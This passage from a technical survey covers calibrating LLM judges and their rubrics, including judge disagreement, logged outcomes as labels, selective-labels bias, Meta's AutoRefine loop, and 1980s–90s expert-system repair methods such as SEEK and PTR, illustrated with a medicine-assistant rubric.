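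The control shows that agreement on SummEval did not rise simply because clauses were rewritten. Extra examples can't explain the gain either, since 16 of the control clauses received them across the three datasets, compared with 12 of the contested ones. The judges' disagreements did show where they were reading the rubric differently.

The judges' disagreements didn't show which reading was right. In the ibuprofen example, an editor might decide that mentioning a pharmacist counts as a referral. If the pharmacists who wrote clause 4 wanted explicit advice to ask one, the judges would then agree on the wrong reading. An editor that guesses wrong about as often as right would increase agreement among the judges without changing their accuracy.

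The contested clauses may actually have been worse choices to rewrite than the control clauses. On all three datasets, agreement with people was lower after rewriting the contested clauses than after rewriting the controls. All three intervals for the difference include zero, though on SummEval only barely (−0.043 to 0.000). Han and Kim also made only one random draw of control clauses, so some of this difference could come from which clauses they drew.

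The study can't rule out that the method sometimes improves accuracy. Its interval for SummEval includes gains of up to 0.021. On HealthBench the edits affected only 15% of the evaluation items, so only a large effect would have been visible. The editor came from the same family as three of the judges, and each clause was rewritten only once. Han and Kim suggest using human labels or the original instructions to choose between readings, but they didn't test this.

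### Dropping contested clauses

A team can also delete the rubric clauses on which judges split. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates how consistently judges can apply each clause. If all the judges agree on *a* of *n* answers, the clause scores (*a* + 1) / (*n* + 2), and the strictest setting keeps only clauses that score at least 0.80. A clause tested on 10 answers therefore needs full agreement on at least 9, which scores 0.83, because 8 scores only 0.75.

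On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, the filter raised kappa between the judges' majority verdict and people from 0.604 to 0.743. This result isn't directly comparable to Han and Kim's, though it looks better. The 0.743 figure covers only the clauses the filter kept, so part of the gain may come from dropping hard questions. On one group of financial tasks, the filter kept 286 of 624 clauses.

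Consistency also predicted accuracy poorly on the legal tasks, where its correlation with human agreement was only 0.127. The judges gave positive verdicts 56–63% of the time, compared with 47% for people, and the filter did not fully remove this mismatch. Chen and colleagues warn that correlated errors can inflate apparent consensus. The method also needs at least three judges to give a useful signal.

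Deleting a vague clause about style makes sense, but deleting clause 2 of the medicine rubric, which covers serious interactions, would be dangerous. Judges may disagree on clause 2 because interactions are hard to recognise, and without it an answer that missed a serious interaction could pass.

### Sending contested cases to experts

Disagreement between models may be more useful for choosing which cases experts should read. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested this on a codebook, a set of written rules for labelling data. Two education experts had spent six months developing one that sorts tutors' remarks into 30 categories, such as giving a hint. He and colleagues went back to the earliest version and had six models from different companies apply it to 6,595 new remarks. They then used the cases on which the models disagreed to revise it in several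 ways:

- A model rewrote the codebook from the disagreements alone.
- Experts checked and edited some of the model's revisions.
- Experts answered questions that a model had written about the disagreements, and a model revised the codebook from their answers.
- Experts labelled 60 disputed remarks each and explained their choices, without seeing the models' labels. A model then revised the codebook from the labels and explanations.

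To compare the codebooks, the six models used each one to label 4,032 other remarks whose labels the experts had agreed on. The accuracies below are averages over eight ways of combining the models' labels.

| Codebook | Accuracy | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest version | 53.4% | |
| Model revision alone | 53.1% | None |
| Experts edit revisions (better of two versions) | 53.7% | 0.9 hours |
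| Experts answer questions (best of four versions) | 60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Experts label and explain | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' own final version | 57.8% | About 300 hours |

The disagreements did not improve accuracy without expert input. In an earlier pilot on 586 remarks, three label-free methods scored between 48.7% and 51.5%, below the original codebook's 55.0%. This fits Han and Kim's result, since in both studies a model could detect that a rule was disputed but could not reliably settle the dispute.

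Three hours of labelling and explaining helped much more than editing a model's proposals. But the 300 hours are the experts' own estimate for the whole annotation project, and what they learned during that project helped them in the shorter exercise. They also did the labelling exercise after the other two. A team whose experts were new to the task might gain less.

The results support using disagreement to find difficult categories. With the earliest codebook, the ten categories with the most disagreement had an F1 score of 0.295, compared with 0.660 for the ten with the least. Labelling and explaining raised the score to 0.568 for the high-disagreement group and 0.727 for the low-disagreement group.

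However, they don't show that choosing disputed cases caused the improvement. No group of experts labelled and explained randomly chosen remarks, so the gain might have come mostly from the explanations. Han and Kim compared disputed clauses with random ones but gave the editor no human labels, while He and colleagues used human labels but had no random comparison. A direct test would give experts equal time on disputed and random cases and compare the resulting rubrics.

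Until someone runs that test, the medicine team can reasonably send its pharmacists the answers the judges disagree on, plus a random sample of the answers they agree on. The team needs the sample to find faults like the one in clause 4, which the judges apply consistently.

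## Using logged outcomes as labels

Logged outcomes are a cheaper source of labels than experts because the team's systems already record them and keep recording new ones as the assistant changes.

Outcomes can expose mistakes that experts miss. In *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, two teams of engineers reviewed AI-written code changes without knowing which had passed hidden tests. They had about five minutes for each change. Of the 36 changes that had failed, one team recognised 3 as incorrect and the other recognised 4.

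The choice of outcome matters, though. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests, even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. The AI agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback. A judge fitted to test results would learn a laxer standard than one fitted to maintainers' decisions. Likewise, if an answer about medicines draws no complaint within 30 days, that shows only that nobody noticed a problem and reported it.

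### Outcomes with other causes

Sometimes an outcome depends on information the judge never had. Suppose a user asks about ibuprofen, gets a sound answer and then has a bad reaction because of another medicine they didn't mention. The log records a bad outcome, but clause 2 covers only the medicines and conditions the user has named. If the team rewrote the clause to fit this case, the judge would fail answers for not guessing what else users take.

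Other outcomes have nothing to do with quality. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) manually sorted 600 rejected pull requests (proposed code changes) written by AI agents. In 38% of cases no person had meaningfully reviewed the request, and another 31% failed for reasons such as a newer request replacing them. Only 22% had a problem in the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found an observable failure by the agent in 126 of 353 rejections (36%), but the share was 24% for Devin and 48% for OpenAI Codex, so the same label can mean different things for different agents. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), 59 of 92 rejections came with no explanation. Some of these may still have been for bad code, but a team that treats every rejection as a sign of bad code will mislabel many sound changes.

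Outcomes also take time to appear. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat describes how the payments company Stripe trains models to block fraudulent card payments. The label is whether the cardholder disputes the charge. A dispute may take two months to arrive, so Stripe leaves the latest 60 days out of its training data. A medicine team that tracks outcomes for 30 days should leave out answers less than 30 days old, and it will still miss harms that take longer to appear.

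### Verdicts that hide outcomes

The judge's verdict also determines which outcomes the team can observe. If the judge blocks an answer, no user can read it or complain about it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem, using bail as its example. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if a bail judge releases that defendant, so the cases with known outcomes aren't a random sample. Medical researchers have long studied a similar problem called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. If only some patients get the definitive test for a disease, their results can make an earlier test look more or less accurate than it was.

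Suppose the medicine judge checks 1,000 further answers. It passes 800, which the assistant sends, and 40 of them turn out to be bad. It blocks the other 200, so they have no logged outcome. According to the log, the judge was right on 760 of 800 answers (95%), and all of its known mistakes are bad answers that it passed. A team that revised the rubric from this log alone would only make it stricter.

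The team picks 40 of the blocked answers at random and has pharmacists label them. The pharmacists label 22 (55%) as good. If that share holds for all 200 blocked answers, the judge wrongly blocked about 110.

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Blocked (estimated) | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The judge was therefore right on about 850 of the 1,000 answers (85%), and wrong blocks were nearly three times as common as wrong passes. With only 40 answers audited, the 95% interval for the share of blocked answers that were good is about 40% to 70%, or 80 to 140 wrong blocks. Even 80 would be twice the number of wrong passes. Without the audit, the number of wrong blocks could be anywhere from 0 to 200, which would put the judge's accuracy between 96% and 76%. The audit narrows the accuracy range to about 82–88%.

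*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two assumptions that allow a team to estimate the missing outcomes exactly, without an audit, from similar answers that the assistant did send. Among cases with the same recorded information, the decision to release must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of release. Human decision-makers often break the first assumption because they notice things that nobody records. An automatic judge is less likely to break it, since the team can log everything the judge reads, but it easily breaks the second. If it applies clause 4 consistently, it blocks every answer without a referral, and the log contains no similar answers to learn from. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the same problem with human experts, since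 nobody observes outcomes for the cases they always reject.

### Comparing two rubrics when outcomes are missing

Selective labels make it easier to test a stricter rubric than a more lenient one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting this problem at a company that made small loans. If a loan officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right, but there was no such record for loans that the officer had refused and the model would have approved.

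Suppose a revised medicine rubric would block 50 of the 800 answers that were sent and pass 60 of the 200 that were blocked. The log contains outcomes for the 50 but not for the 60. On those 60 answers, the new rubric could make anywhere from 60 fewer mistakes than the old one to 60 more. D'Amour gives a general formula for the width of this range. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the width is twice the share of all cases that the old rubric blocked and the new one would pass, which here is 2 × 6% = 12 percentage points.

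Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Researchers start with the cases that the most lenient judge released, where most outcomes are known. They then have a model reject the riskiest of these until it releases as many defendants as a stricter judge, and compare the model's failure rate with that judge's. A team could do something similar if it had once used a more lenient rubric on comparable questions.

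Another solution is to use both rubrics live and assign answers to them at random. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that identifies the difference in mistakes between two live systems even though neither system's blocked cases have outcomes. Suppose each rubric judges 1,000 answers. The old one sends 800, of which 40 are bad, and the new one sends 850, of which 42 are bad. Because the assignment is random, both groups should contain about the same unknown number of bad answers, B. The wrong blocks are then:

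- Old rubric: 200 blocked, of which B − 40 are bad, so 240 − B are good
- New rubric: 150 blocked, of which B − 42 are bad, so 192 − B are good

B cancels when we subtract one from the other, leaving a difference of 48 fewer wrong blocks and 2 more wrong passes for the new rubric. With groups of this size, chance could still change both differences considerably. The method also exposes users to any new mistakes, so a team should first check the new rubric on expert-labelled answers.

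### Audits and random release

Stripe had to deal with selective labels after its first fraud model began blocking payments. A year later, the company trained a new model in the same way, and it performed much worse. Manapat attributes this mainly to the training data, because the first model had blocked much of the fraud the second needed to learn from.

Stripe's remedy was to let a few suspicious payments through at random. In Manapat's illustration, a model blocks payments with a risk score above 50, except for a random 5%. Out of a million payments, 100,000 score above 50, and 5,000 of these go through. If 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, each represents 20 similar payments, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. If another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below 50, the model catches 80,000 / 90,000, or 89%, of all fraud. Stripe gives the released payments the same weight of 20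 when it trains the next model.

Manapat recommends releasing more of the payments that score just above the threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain, and very few of those with the highest scores. Each released payment then gets a weight of one divided by its chance of release. Releasing more payments narrows the error bars but lets through more fraud.

A medicine team can't put a price on its mistakes so easily. It would be wrong to send a user a blocked answer that might contain an overdose, however useful the data. But the team could randomly release answers that failed only clause 4, which requires suggesting a doctor or pharmacist, once a pharmacist had confirmed that the questions were routine. For all other blocked answers it can use audits, which put no user at risk. It can combine the released and audited answers in one estimate by weighting them in the same way.

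Audits produce expert opinions rather than outcomes, so they miss problems that pharmacists generally don't know about, such as an obscure drug interaction. Randomly releasing low-risk answers is therefore worth the trouble even if the team has enough pharmacists to audit everything.

### How AutoRefine fits a judge to outcomes

Shahidi and colleagues built AutoRefine to calibrate judges of AI-written code changes from outcomes that Meta already logged. Other loops that edit judges' prompts mostly learn from human grades. AutoRefine works as follows:

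1. The judge uses its current prompt to pass or fail each change in a training set of about 125. It sees the title, the summary, the code, and either a known correct solution or a plan for testing the change.
2. The loop compares the verdicts with the outcomes and calculates Scott's pi.
3. For each disagreement, a language model reads the judge's reasoning and the outcome and proposes edits to the prompt. Every new reason to fail a change has to come with a reason to pass one.
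4. A second call to the model applies the edits without exceeding a maximum length.
5. After at most five rounds, the loop picks the version that does best on a separate selection set.

The pairing rule stops the judge from drifting towards rejecting everything. For the medicine judge, an editor might add "fail an answer whose total daily dose exceeds the leaflet's limit" and pair it with "pass an answer that splits an allowed daily dose differently". The length cap limits how many special cases the prompt can collect. Shahidi and colleagues didn't report a test of the loop without these two rules, so it is unclear how much either helps.

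The first trial of the loop used reliable labels. An AI agent attempted programming tasks from Meta's own code base, and hidden tests determined whether each attempt worked. The judge compared each attempt with the solution Meta had used, but did not see the tests. On 85 held-out tasks, 13 of them failures, calibration raised pi from 0.36 to 0.60. Changing only the judge's pass mark could not account for this gain, since even the best pass mark, chosen using the test results, gave 0.42.

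With only 13 failures, the gain comes from a small number of verdicts. The share of failures caught rose from 50% to 64%, about two more failures, and the share of good attempts passed rose from 89% to 95%, about four more out of 72. Repeated runs on the same attempts gave similar scores, and the 95% intervals for the gain over a judge with a tuned pass mark excluded zero. But Shahidi and colleagues ran the calibration itself only once per setting.

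### A teacher that can abstain

Most outcome labels are less reliable than test results, so AutoRefine has an optional first stage in which another language model, called the teacher, reviews the training labels. The teacher receives the same material as the judge, plus the outcome. If it can explain the outcome from that material, it keeps the label and records the reason, which later helps the model that edits the prompt. It can also correct a label that the material clearly contradicts, though it did so for only 2 of 512 real accept-or-abandon labels. If it can't explain the outcome, it abstains and the loop drops the case. The rise in pi from 0.36 to 0.60 didn't involve the teacher, because those labels were already reliable.

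When Shahidi and colleagues took away the known correct solution, the teacher abstained on 12 of 13 hidden-test failures in the selection set and on none of the 72 successes. Its explanation each time was that the code looked correct and only the hidden tests revealed the fault. The engineers who reviewed a sample of these changes did little better. A high abstention rate therefore means that the judge needs more information and that editing the prompt will probably not help much. If the medicine teacher kept abstaining on bad reactions to medicines that users hadn't mentioned, the assistant might need to ask users what else they take.

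The teacher may abstain too readily. A judge calibrated without the correct solutions caught 5 of the same 13 failures, including at least 4 that the teacher had judged inexplicable, though the loop also used these cases to choose the judge's prompt, which inflates the result. The teacher could also make the opposite mistake, inventing a reason because it knows the change failed. Shahidi and colleagues could mechanically check five of the teacher's claims about defects, and four were correct.

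One test of how well the teacher removes wrong labels used 185 changes by an agent that makes Meta's code run faster, with a quarter of the labels reversed at random. The teacher set aside 13 of the 24 accepted changes that were mislabeled "abandoned", compared with 16 of the 73 that people really had abandoned. The share of wrong labels fell from 24.9% to 20.4%. On the hidden-test tasks it fell from 25.2% to 14.0%, but the teacher set aside so many genuine failures there that dropping every failure label would have worked equally well.

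The teacher was much worse at noticing failures labelled as passes. It kept 19 of the 22 abandoned changes mislabelled "accepted", and these made up nearly two-thirds of the wrong labels that remained. Shahidi and colleagues designed the prompt to question fails more closely than passes because they mainly wanted the judge to stop rejecting good changes, and they say other users can tune it. This preference would be dangerous for the medicine assistant, because a harmful answer that nobody complained about would stay in the training data as an example of a good one. The team should tell the teacher to question passes at least as closely as fails, and have pharmacists check a random sample of the passes it keeps.

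On the agent's real labels, the teacher abstained on 60% of the changes abandoned after code review, 32% of those abandoned as drafts and 5.5% of those accepted. Reviewers' comments partly support its choices. Where comments explained why a reviewed change was abandoned, they cited a problem visible in the code for 13 of the 19 changes that the teacher kept and 14 of the 38 on which it abstained. The other reasons included duplicates and a bot that closed old requests. So the teacher tended to abstain on labels with causes not visible in the code, but it also abstained on 14 that the judge could have learned from.

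### Recalibrating when the work changes

Meta's team had tuned this agent's judge on an earlier version of the agent's workflow. Shahidi and colleagues recalibrated the judge on 125 changes, 19 of which the teacher set aside. They then tested the original and recalibrated judges on changes that had not been used for training or selection.

| Test cases | Accepted changes that the judge passed | Abandoned changes that the judge failed | Scott's pi |
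|---|---|---|---|
| 17 from the current workflow | 6 of 8 → 8 of 8 | 4 of 9 → 5 of 9 | 0.16 → 0.51 |
| 16 from older workflows | 6 of 8 → 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 → 3 of 8 | 0.50 → −0.02 |

The rise in pi on current changes corresponds to only three more correct verdicts, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.00 to 0.74. The fall on older changes corresponds to four fewer correct verdicts. Pi rose by a similar amount, from 0.07 to 0.38, on a larger set of 43 current changes, but 26 of them were used to help select the new prompt. Shahidi and colleagues also didn't compare the result with a judge calibrated on all 125 labels, so they haven't shown that the teacher's abstentions improved the final judge.

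The older changes came mostly from three kinds of optimisation that the agent now rarely attempts, so the loss mattered little to Meta. It would matter to a medicine team that recalibrated its judge on winter questions about colds and flu and made it worse on hay fever. A team should keep older cases in its selection set as long as users still ask about them.

### When a verdict changes the outcome

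Logged outcomes, like expert labels, carry the risk that people followed a verdict they could see. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50%. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame if a released defendant committed another offence.

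This can make a faulty judge look accurate. Suppose the pharmacists who audit the 40 blocked answers can see the judge's verdicts, and therefore mark 11 of the 22 good answers as bad. The estimate of wrong blocks would fall from 110 to 55. Fitting the rubric to these labels would then train the judge to repeat its mistakes, and its measured agreement with the pharmacists would rise.

AutoRefine faced the same risk. Meta's team used the old judge's verdicts to help decide which of the agent's drafts to publish for review, and a draft that the team abandoned counted as a failure. Shahidi and colleagues therefore checked when each verdict became visible. In their evaluation, 36 of the 43 current changes and all 16 older ones came from before the verdicts entered the workflow, so the old judge can't have influenced those labels. On those 36 current changes, pi rose from 0.05 to 0.44, slightly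 more than on all 43. Any influence on the other seven labels would have made the old judge look better than it was and the improvement look smaller.

The check covers the cases used for evaluation but not the 125 used for training. The teacher's abstentions raise some concern about later labels. The share of abandoned drafts it couldn't explain rose from 23% before the judge was added to the workflow to 45% afterwards. The team may have been abandoning sound drafts because the judge had failed them. However, the unexplained share of changes abandoned after code review also rose, from 39% to 71%, so the agent's work or the reviewers' habits may have changed as well.

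A team can limit the verdict's influence on logged outcomes by recording whether anyone saw the verdict before deciding the outcome, and by hiding it in a random share of cases. If people abandon failed answers more often when they can see the judge's verdict, the team should fit its rubric only to cases where the verdict was hidden.

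## How expert systems were repaired from misclassified cases

Once a team has labels it trusts, it has to work out which criterion caused each error and how to change that criterion. Engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from if-then rules supplied by specialists. The rules were usually roughly right, and engineers found the errors by running the program on cases that specialists had already solved and comparing the conclusions.

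An obvious way to repair an expert system was to fix the rule behind each wrong conclusion. An early program, TEIRESIAS, helped experts do this one case at a time. But Politakis and Weiss (1982), in *A System for Empirical Experimentation with Expert Knowledge*, point out that TEIRESIAS didn't directly work out how a new rule would affect cases the system had already handled. Their program, SEEK, tested each change on a whole library of solved cases.

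### Case counts in SEEK

SEEK revised a system that diagnosed connective tissue diseases, such as lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. Rheumatologists had listed major and minor findings for each disease, and each rule gave a definite, probable or possible diagnosis for a certain combination of findings. For example, four major findings, a positive test for one antibody and no positive test for another gave a definite diagnosis of mixed connective tissue disease. If several diagnoses fitted a patient, the system chose the one with the highest confidence.

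The library had 121 patients, and a diagnosis counted as correct if at least two of three rheumatologists agreed on it. The rules were right for 89 patients (74%), but for only 9 of the 33 with mixed connective tissue disease. SEEK examined each misdiagnosed patient and marked two rules:

- The rule that produced the wrong diagnosis got a mark for specialisation, meaning that it should perhaps apply less often.
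- Among the rules for the correct diagnosis that were strong enough to override the wrong one, the rule closest to being satisfied got a mark for generalisation, meaning that it should perhaps apply more often.

Rule 56 gave a possible diagnosis of mixed connective tissue disease to anyone with at least three major findings. It had eight marks for generalisation and none for specialisation. SEEK then applied eleven heuristics that turned such counts into proposals. One heuristic applies when a rule has more marks for generalisation than for specialisation and patients most often lack major findings. It lowers the number of major findings the rule requires. SEEK therefore proposed relaxing Rule 56.

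The expert discarded any proposal that conflicted with medical knowledge. SEEK tested the others on the cases of all 121 patients, and the expert accepted or rejected each one after seeing the results. Lowering the requirement in Rule 56 from three findings to two raised the number of correct diagnoses to 97 (80%). The eight additional patients diagnosed correctly all had mixed connective tissue disease, and no other disease lost a correct diagnosis. But Politakis and Weiss measured this gain on the same patients whose cases had led to the change, so it doesn't show how well the new rule would work on other patients.

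The counts also couldn't show whether the change made medical sense. Rule 55 already gave the same possible diagnosis to patients with two major findings and a positive antibody test. Once two findings were enough for Rule 56, the antibody test in Rule 55 no longer mattered. A rheumatologist has to decide whether the test can be ignored, however many cases the change corrects.

### Automatic repair in SEEK2

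Ginsberg, Weiss and Politakis (1985), in *SEEK2*, automated the whole cycle and extended it to a wider range of rules. Weiss and Kulikowski (1990), in *Empirical Analysis and Refinement of Expert System Knowledge Bases*, reprint a fuller account of how it worked. For each rule SEEK2 estimated the benefit of generalising as

expected gain = Gen − (SpecA + SpecB)

Gen is the number of cases that the rule would have corrected if it had applied, counting only cases in which it was the rule closest to applying. SpecA is the number of cases in which the system would have reached the correct conclusion if this rule alone had not applied. SpecB covers wrong conclusions that several rules supported.

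In an invented example, a rule for lupus has a Gen of 6, a SpecA of 1 and a SpecB of 0, so the expected gain is 5. When SEEK2 tries the change on all 20 cases, the number correct rises from 12 to 15, a gain of only 3. The actual gain can be smaller because a rule may still not apply after one small change, and the change can affect cases that were right before. SEEK2 used the estimate only to decide which proposals to try first. In each round, it tested every proposal, kept the one with the largest actual gain across all diagnoses and started again, until no proposal helped.

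To see whether the repairs worked on new patients, SEEK2's developers divided the rheumatology cases at random into two halves. Accuracy rose from 69% to 98% on the half used for the repairs and from 78% to 93% on the other half, a gain about half as large. Swapping the halves gave similar results. Before any repair, accuracy on the two halves differed by nine points, which shows how much a random split can matter in a small library.

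A later test shows how much damage to rules can go undetected when they are checked against a set of solved cases. Weiss and Kulikowski randomly altered rules that correctly diagnosed computer network faults in all 74 stored cases, then had the program repair them.

| Random alterations | Cases right after damage | Repairs made | Cases right after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 72 | 1 | 74 |
| 64 | 66 | 2 | 74 |
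| 128 | 57 | 5 | 72 |
| 256 | 47 | 6 | 72 |

Two repairs restored every verdict after 64 alterations, so most of the alterations presumably remained in place. Some may have been harmless, and others may have affected faults that none of the 74 cases contained. Similarly, a medicine rubric could agree with experts on all 200 answers in the revision set and still have a bad clause about a drug that none of those answers mentioned.

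Another weakness of making one repair at a time is that SEEK2 would never find two changes that help only in combination. Wilkins and Ma (1989), in *Sociopathic Knowledge Bases*, argue that rules can each be correct and still do harm together. For instance, two sound clues that usually occur together might count twice towards the same diagnosis. In such a system, changing or deleting the rules that led to wrong conclusions doesn't produce the best set of rules. They also showed that finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast on large systems.

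### Blame in a chain of rules

In many expert systems the conclusion of one rule is a condition of another, so a wrong verdict may come from a fault several steps back. Koppel, Feldman and Segre (1994), in *Bias-Driven Revision of Logical Domain Theories*, developed a method called Probabilistic Theory Revision (PTR) to find it. They illustrate the method with a deliberately flawed theory about when to buy shares in a soft-drink company:

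- C1: Buy if demand will increase and the company faces no product liability.
- C2: The company faces product liability if the product is popular and the packaging is unsafe.
- C3: Demand will increase if the product is popular and has an established market.
- C4: Demand will increase if there is a new market and the flavour is superior.

Anything not listed as a fact counts as false. The theory gives the wrong answer on four of six examples.

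| Example | Facts | Right answer | Theory's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Popular product, unsafe packaging, established market | Don't buy | Don't buy |
| 2 | Unsafe packaging, new market | Buy | Don't buy |
| 3 | Popular product, established market, celebrity endorsement | Buy | Buy |
| 4 | Popular product, established market, superior flavour | Don't buy | Buy |
| 5 | Popular product, established market, ecologically correct | Don't buy | Buy |
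| 6 | New market, celebrity endorsement | Buy | Don't buy |

There are four ways to revise such a theory. Adding a condition to a rule or deleting a rule makes a conclusion harder to reach, while adding a rule or deleting a condition makes it easier. The effect reverses for any conclusion whose rule puts a "no" or "not" before the first conclusion. For example, deleting a condition from C2 makes product liability easier to conclude, and so makes "buy" harder to reach.

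Several repairs would correct example 2. One could delete superior flavour from C4, delete both conditions from C3, drop the demand requirement from C1, or add a rule to buy whenever there is unsafe packaging and a new market. To choose between these repairs, PTR starts with a confidence p for every rule and condition, which is the probability that it needs no repair. Experts can supply these numbers. Otherwise PTR uses defaults, which are higher for rules and conditions that affect more verdicts. PTR never changes a rule or condition with a confidence of 1.

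PTR then goes through the examples one at a time, in random order, and makes two passes through the theory for each:

1. The upward pass starts from the facts and works up to the final conclusion. It calculates a value u for each element. For a condition, u is the chance that the condition doesn't block its rule, either because the facts satisfy it or because it doesn't belong in the rule. At the top, the pass gives the probability that the correct theory would say "buy".
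2. The downward pass starts from the right answer and works back down, calculating an updated value v for each element.

The new confidence is then

new p = 1 − (1 − p) × v / u

Koppel and colleagues show that this value is exactly the probability that the element is sound given the example, provided that the only possible errors are surplus elements, these errors are independent of each other, and each element feeds into just one conclusion. Otherwise, it is an approximation.

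In example 2, the packaging is unsafe and the market is new. Suppose that the four conditions in C3 and C4 each have a confidence of 0.9 and that everything else is certain. (These values are invented to keep the arithmetic short.) C4's only unmet condition is a superior flavour, so C4 leads to "buy" if that condition is wrong, which has a probability of 0.1. Both of C3's conditions, a popular product and an established market, are unmet, so C3 leads to "buy" only if both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The probability that at least one of the two rules leads to "buy" is 1 − (0.9 × 0.99) = 0.109.

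The right answer is "buy", so at least one of the rules must be too strict. For superior flavour, u is 0.1 and v is 0.1 / 0.109 = 0.917, so its confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.083. For popular product, u is also 0.1 but v is only 0.174, so its confidence falls to 0.826. The confidence of established market falls by the same amount. Superior flavour's confidence falls the most because deleting that condition alone would correct the answer, whereas deleting just one of the conditions in C3 would not. New market keeps its confidence of 0.9 because it was satisfied and can't have blocked anything.

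PTR repairs an element when its confidence falls below a threshold, here 0.1. In Koppel and colleagues' run, which had different starting values, C3 was the first to fall below it, after three examples. PTR then compared the probability of the right answer with and without C3 for all six examples. A rule counts as needed for an example if it more than doubles this probability, and as destructive if it more than halves it. C3 was needed for example 3, where it raised the probability 136-fold, and destructive for examples 4 and 5.

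At least one example needed C3, so instead of deleting it, PTR used a standard learning algorithm to find a fact that separated example 3 from examples 4 and 5. The algorithm chose celebrity endorsement, and PTR added this as a third condition. Three examples later, the confidence in superior flavour also fell below the threshold. No example needed that condition, so PTR deleted it, and the theory was then right on all six examples.

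The repaired theory fits the examples, but an investor might not believe it. It now predicts higher demand for any drink with a new market, whatever its taste, and it makes celebrity endorsement essential for an established drink based on three examples. In SEEK, an expert was asked to approve such changes, but in PTR the expert can influence them only in advance, through the starting confidences.

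PTR also assumes that every label is correct. If any example's classification still doesn't match its label after a full round, PTR raises the threshold and runs another round. Koppel and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it ends with every example classified as labeled. This is a drawback when some labels are wrong. In the medicine team's revision set, a method like PTR would change the rubric until it reproduced the experts' 8 mistakes. Koppel and colleagues acknowledge the problem and mention a modified version that treats a label as possibly wrong when the theory strongly supports a different classification.

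### Experiments with PTR

Koppel and colleagues first tested PTR on a theory for recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. Applied strictly, the theory classified none of 106 test sequences as promoters, although half were. PTR and an older method, EITHER, both repaired the theory well enough to outperform a program that learned from the examples alone, and PTR's lead over EITHER grew with the number of training examples.

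However, the original theory needed very little repair. Without any training, Koppel and colleagues scored each sequence by how close it came to satisfying the rules, and labelled the top half as promoters. This was right for 100 of the 106 sequences (94%), better than any of the trained methods did with 90 examples. The method required knowing that about half the sequences were promoters, but the result suggests that the rules mostly tested for the right features and were too strict only in requiring all of them at once.

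A medicine team could make the same check before it rewrites any clause. If the experts' good answers nearly always meet at least four of the five clauses and the bad ones meet fewer, the fault may lie in the requirement to meet all five. (It couldn't simply lower the pass mark to four, because an answer with a dangerous dose might meet all the others.)

The promoter data also contained 13 sequences that differed considerably from the rest. When Koppel and colleagues used only the other 93, accuracy on unseen sequences was 99.2%, but a theory trained on all 93 scored below 40% on the 13. High accuracy on unseen cases therefore holds only for cases similar to those used in training.

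For a harder test, they wrote an artificial theory with four levels of rules and added up to 15 errors. With all 15, the theory classified only 54.5% of examples correctly. Since they knew the correct theory, they could compare PTR's repairs with the actual errors. PTR usually changed less than was needed to fully restore the theory. When the only errors were three surplus rules, it typically deleted one and left the other two. The theory then classified every training and test example correctly, so the two remaining errors had no visible effect, much like the unrepaired damage in the network rules.

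PTR worked faster and more accurately when the starting confidences were lower for the faulty elements and higher for the sound ones. But Koppel and colleagues set these confidences using the known errors, so the test shows how much good advice from an expert would help but doesn't show whether experts can give it.

### Fewest repairs, trained networks and many candidates

Other methods made different compromises between accuracy, speed and readability. EITHER, by Ourston and Mooney, searched for the smallest set of rules and conditions whose repair would correct every example. A short list of repairs is easy for an expert to review. But, as Koppel and colleagues explain, EITHER had to list the possible partial proofs of each example, and their number can grow exponentially with the size of the theory. It also couldn't handle rules such as C1, which depend on an intermediate conclusion being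 false. Its repaired promoter theory grew from 78 rules and conditions with 20 training examples to 106 with 80, while PTR's versions stayed about the same size.

KBANN, by Towell and Shavlik, converted the rules into a neural network, trained the network on the examples and translated the result back into rules. Some of the new rules applied when a weighted sum of their conditions passed a threshold. With 90 training examples, the revised promoter theory had an average of 10 rules and 102 conditions. An expert would struggle to tell whether any one of those rules was wrong.

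*Effective and Efficient Knowledge Base Refinement* (Carbonara and Sleeman, 1999) describes STALKER, a system that took the opposite approach to EITHER. It proposed many alternative repairs for each misclassified example and tested them all. An earlier version, KRUST, did this slowly because it built and ran a complete new system for every proposal. STALKER instead used a truth maintenance system, which records what each conclusion depends on, to work out the effect of a change without rerunning everything. Carbonara and Sleeman attribute STALKER's advantage over other systems to the large number of alternative repairs.

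These methods also differ in how they treat a rule that seems to cause only errors. PTR deletes it if no example needs it. *DLGref2* (Webb, 1993) describes a program that leaves such a rule alone, assuming that the examples don't cover what the rule is for. Webb adds that experts find it very frustrating when a program removes important parts of their work without good reason. His approach is safer for the medicine rubric, since PTR's logic would favour deleting clause 2 if it had wrongly failed two answers and not yet caught a bad one.

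### Exceptions and cornerstone cases

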